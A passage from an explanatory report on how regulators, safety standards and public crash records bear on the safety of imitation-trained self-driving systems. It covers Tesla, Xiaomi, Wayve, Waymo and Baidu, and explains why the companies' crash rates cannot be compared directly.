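Regulators generally ask for evidence that the whole car is safe and don't require either architecture. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with tests and reports on cars in service. They also require the car to obey traffic laws, so a policy that has learned to roll through stop signs would not comply, even if it closely resembles human driving. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards instead of seeking approval before sale, although states can require permits for driverless cars.

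PwC's Fujita expects a new United Nations rule, Regulation 185, to take effect in 2027 and wants Japan to use it in evaluating and operating automated vehicles.

The safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electronics and software, and its strictest level is ASIL D. A network that runs as designed but fails to recognize a cyclist has no fault in this sense. ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers commonly present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough for a defined use.

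According to NVIDIA, regulators want proof that the whole system behaves reliably, contains faults before they spread and stays within the conditions it was designed for. NVIDIA sells products for this purpose, including rule-based guardrails and an operating system that meets ASIL D. Certifying the operating system helps ensure that the network runs correctly, but it doesn't show that the network drives well.

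ISO 26262 also gives companies a reason to add a checker. It allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between two parts and, in some cases, to place the strictest demands on a simple checker instead of the complex planner. The two parts must be sufficiently independent, so the company has to show that the planner and the checker will not both miss a cyclist for the same reason.

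## The record of learned drivers on public roads

A good safety record with driver assistance is weak evidence that a car could drive without a human. Cars with driver assistance usually crash only when the system makes a dangerous mistake and the human supervisor doesn't correct it in time. Suppose a system makes one such mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99 of every 100. The cars then crash once per million miles, but they would crash a hundred times as often without supervision.

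### Driver assistance

#### Tesla's FSD (Supervised)

Before 2024, hand-written code did much of the planning in Tesla's city driving. Tesla says version 12 replaced more than 300,000 lines of this code with a network trained on millions of video clips. The company extended the network to highways later in 2024 and released version 14 in October 2025. All these versions require a human supervisor in customers' cars.

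Tesla publishes the average distance its cars travel between crashes with FSD (Supervised) and compares it with an average for American drivers. It does not publish how often drivers take over, which would reveal more about the network. Drivers can also switch the system off when the road looks difficult, which leaves those miles out of the system's record.

Federal investigators have found problems with drivers' supervision of these systems. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. The investigation found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention, but crashes continued, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

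Two later investigations concern FSD itself. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened a broader investigation, covering 2.88 million cars, into traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. According to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car entered an intersection on red and collided with another vehicle.

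A network might run a red light because it misreads the signal, as some owners alleged, or because it responds to a misleading cue, such as the car in the next lane setting off, which would be causal confusion. It might also have learned from drivers who don't stop completely. This last explanation fits the complaints about incomplete stops better than the six crashes, because few people drive into cross traffic on red. NHTSA also found repeated violations at one intersection in Maryland, which suggests that something about the intersection, perhaps the position of its signals, caused the errors. To settle the question, engineers would need to know what the network detected and which parts of the image influenced its plan, and Tesla has not made that information public.

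Less is known about several fatal crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged, but the public version of its data is redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the records of three other deaths are also redacted. Companies must report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so "engaged" doesn't establish that the system was steering when the car crashed. Without the redacted details, outsiders can't tell whether a network trained by imitation made the mistake.

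#### Xiaomi and Wayve

Xiaomi began offering end-to-end driver assistance in China in 2025. In March of that year, one of its SU7 sedans crashed on a highway in Anhui province, killing three people. Xiaomi said the car was traveling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it approached a lane closed for construction. The system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, at about 97 km/h.

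At 116 km/h, a driver who needs one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² takes about 97 meters to stop. The car covers that distance in three seconds at its original speed, so the warning left little or no margin. The crash is weak evidence about imitation learning because the car was a base model with a simpler system than the end-to-end one Xiaomi was introducing. Still, a closed lane is a fairly rare scene, and late braking is a known weakness of policies that continue their own motion. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars to update their highway assistance. China's market regulator said the system might not adequately recognize, warn of or handle extreme situations.

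Nissan plans to sell Wayve's system in its Elgrand van in Japan by March 2028, according to Claims Journal. Wayve says it has tested its software in hundreds of cities without mapping them first. This suggests the network can cope with unfamiliar streets, but Wayve gives no takeover or crash rate to show how well.

### Driverless operation

#### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car to monitor it. On September 3, 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service there. The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger cannot take over in the usual way.

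NHTSA opened an audit of the car's certification the same day. The agency is examining how Tesla concluded that the car meets federal vehicle standards, and whether it relied on treating some of those standards as inapplicable (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit does not cover how well the network drives.

The following month, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. The agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists an estimated 1,000 vehicles and no crashes or injuries. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

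If the car sped near a school as alleged, it could have copied the habit from recorded drivers, many of whom do the same. But school-zone limits often apply only at certain times, so the car might have misread a sign or failed to recognize that the limit was active. A video of the car's speed can't show which of these was the cause.

#### Waymo's mileage and crash rates

Waymo has by far the most extensive public record of driverless operation. Its cars combine imitation, reinforcement learning, detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and a separate system that checks each planned path. Waymo's record therefore doesn't show how safely a network trained only by imitation would drive.

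By July 2026, Waymo offered paid rides in about a dozen cities. Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). They had driven a total of 220.6 million driverless miles through March 2026, and Waymo reported a total of 271 million in September.

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo first calculates how often human-driven passenger vehicles have police-reported crashes in the areas where its cars operate, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Finally, because drivers don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, it divides the injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68.

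Through March 2026, Waymo had 0.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.91. That benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, it would be about 2.66 and the reduction 73 percent. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82 percent less frequent, and Waymo makes no such correction for them.

The size of the reduction varies by crash type. The table compares the number of injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, regardless of fault, with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance.

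| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 340 | 13 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 139 | 73 |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 56 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 38 | 6 |

The intersection result is consistent with Waymo's earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. In that study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because a car has limited control over what the driver behind it does.

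#### An independent comparison

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. This avoided estimating how many crashes people fail to report, but the judgments were subjective.

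Waymo vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice.

Some results are based on very few crashes. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, but its cars had only two crashes there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the study, but by the 3/n rule, 50 million miles without a fatal crash shows only that the rate is below about 6 per 100 million miles, compared with about 2.2 for human drivers in the study.

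In both studies, Waymo's cars crash less often than people, but the human benchmarks can differ greatly. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from location, because Waymo gives extra weight to the busy streets its cars use, while the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs. Waymo's own rate of 0.70 is 90 percent below its benchmark and would be 45 percent below the IIHS one, although the second comparison mixes two definitions of an injury crash.

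Both benchmarks also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues therefore caution that a lower crash rate than the average human's does not by itself make a car safe.

#### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading children and stay stopped until it turns off its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street. Waymo blamed a software fault, updated its cars by November 17 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. (A recall of this kind can consist of a software update.)

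In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened afterward, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The public filing doesn't give the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate whether they became rarer per mile as the fleet grew.

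On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus.

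In this case, the car stopped correctly, and a remote human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Imitation could have contributed only indirectly, if training left the policy too uncertain about the scene to handle it without help. The assistant's error does not explain the earlier software fault, however. Drivers normally stop and then continue at a stop sign, so a policy trained on few examples of school buses might do the same at a school bus. But the recall covered software released from August 20, 2025, until the November 5 release, and a fault that appears with a particular release could come from a retrained network or an ordinary programming change. Which of these caused the fault is unclear from Waymo's public explanation.

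#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In June 2026, it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Another recall in November covered 4,488 cars after cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

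These failures look like examples of the rare-scene problem. Recordings contain thousands of ordinary freeway entrances for each closed one, and the arrangement of cones, signs and barriers differs from site to site. The map is another possible cause. Waymo treats its maps as an additional input, like a sensor, and a map that still shows the ramp as open could outweigh weak evidence that it is closed. The fault would then lie in how the system combines its sources of information, not in what it learned from human drivers. Either explanation could account for a car entering a closed ramp.

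The freeway failures also don't affect the crash rates above, because both comparisons exclude freeways.

#### A child near a school

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. In Waymo's simulation, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph.

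If these figures are right, the car braked no later than a person would have. But a careful driver may slow down near a school at drop-off time before any child appears, though recordings also include many drivers who don't. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations, but they can't use Waymo's simulation of a human driver to determine whether the car should already have been driving more slowly.

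#### Wayve and Baidu

Wayve's driverless plans depend on partners. In June 2026, it announced that Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, would build robotaxis with Wayve's system for Uber's network. Uber expected London's first robotaxis within months. Earlier that year, a Reuters reporter rode in a Wayve car in the San Francisco Bay Area with Wayve's chief executive in the driver's seat, so the ride demonstrated supervised driving.

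In China, Baidu operates a driverless service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan and other cities. By the end of October 2025, the company reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week and 140 million driverless kilometers (87 million miles) in total. These figures measure the size of the service but not its safety. Baidu also uses detailed maps, and it is unclear how much of its cars' driving comes from imitation. In August 2025, one of its robotaxis fell into a construction pit in Chongqing while carrying a passenger. Either a rare scene or outdated map information could explain the fall, as with Waymo's closed ramps.

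### Why the companies' figures cannot be compared

Even if Tesla reported a longer distance between crashes with FSD (Supervised) than Waymo does for its robotaxis, that would not show which network drives better. Tesla's figure includes highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, while Waymo's published comparisons exclude freeways. Tesla's drivers also prevent some crashes by taking over.

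The definition of a crash matters just as much. Tesla counts a crash toward FSD's record if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Until June 2025, that rule also required operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues found incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot.

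Waymo's record shows how much counting minor crashes can change the comparison with human drivers. Its driverless cars had 372 crash reports, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is 83 percent higher than the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. After the researchers removed minor crashes, Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate.

Reporting also depends on who knows about a crash. A robotaxi's sensors record even a light touch, and its operator is legally required to report crashes that meet the federal criteria. People often don't report minor crashes, partly to avoid higher insurance premiums. A company that makes driver-assistance systems may not learn of a minor crash unless the car transmits data or the owner complains.

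Injury rates depend on how many people are in the cars. Almost half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of those involving occupied cars. Empty cars spare people from injury, but this doesn't mean the system is better at avoiding crashes. They can also add traffic.

Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most companies because US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every company to report its miles by month, location and type of supervision, and to describe each crash in a standardized format. They had to read hundreds of crash reports by hand, which will become impractical as fleets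 grow.
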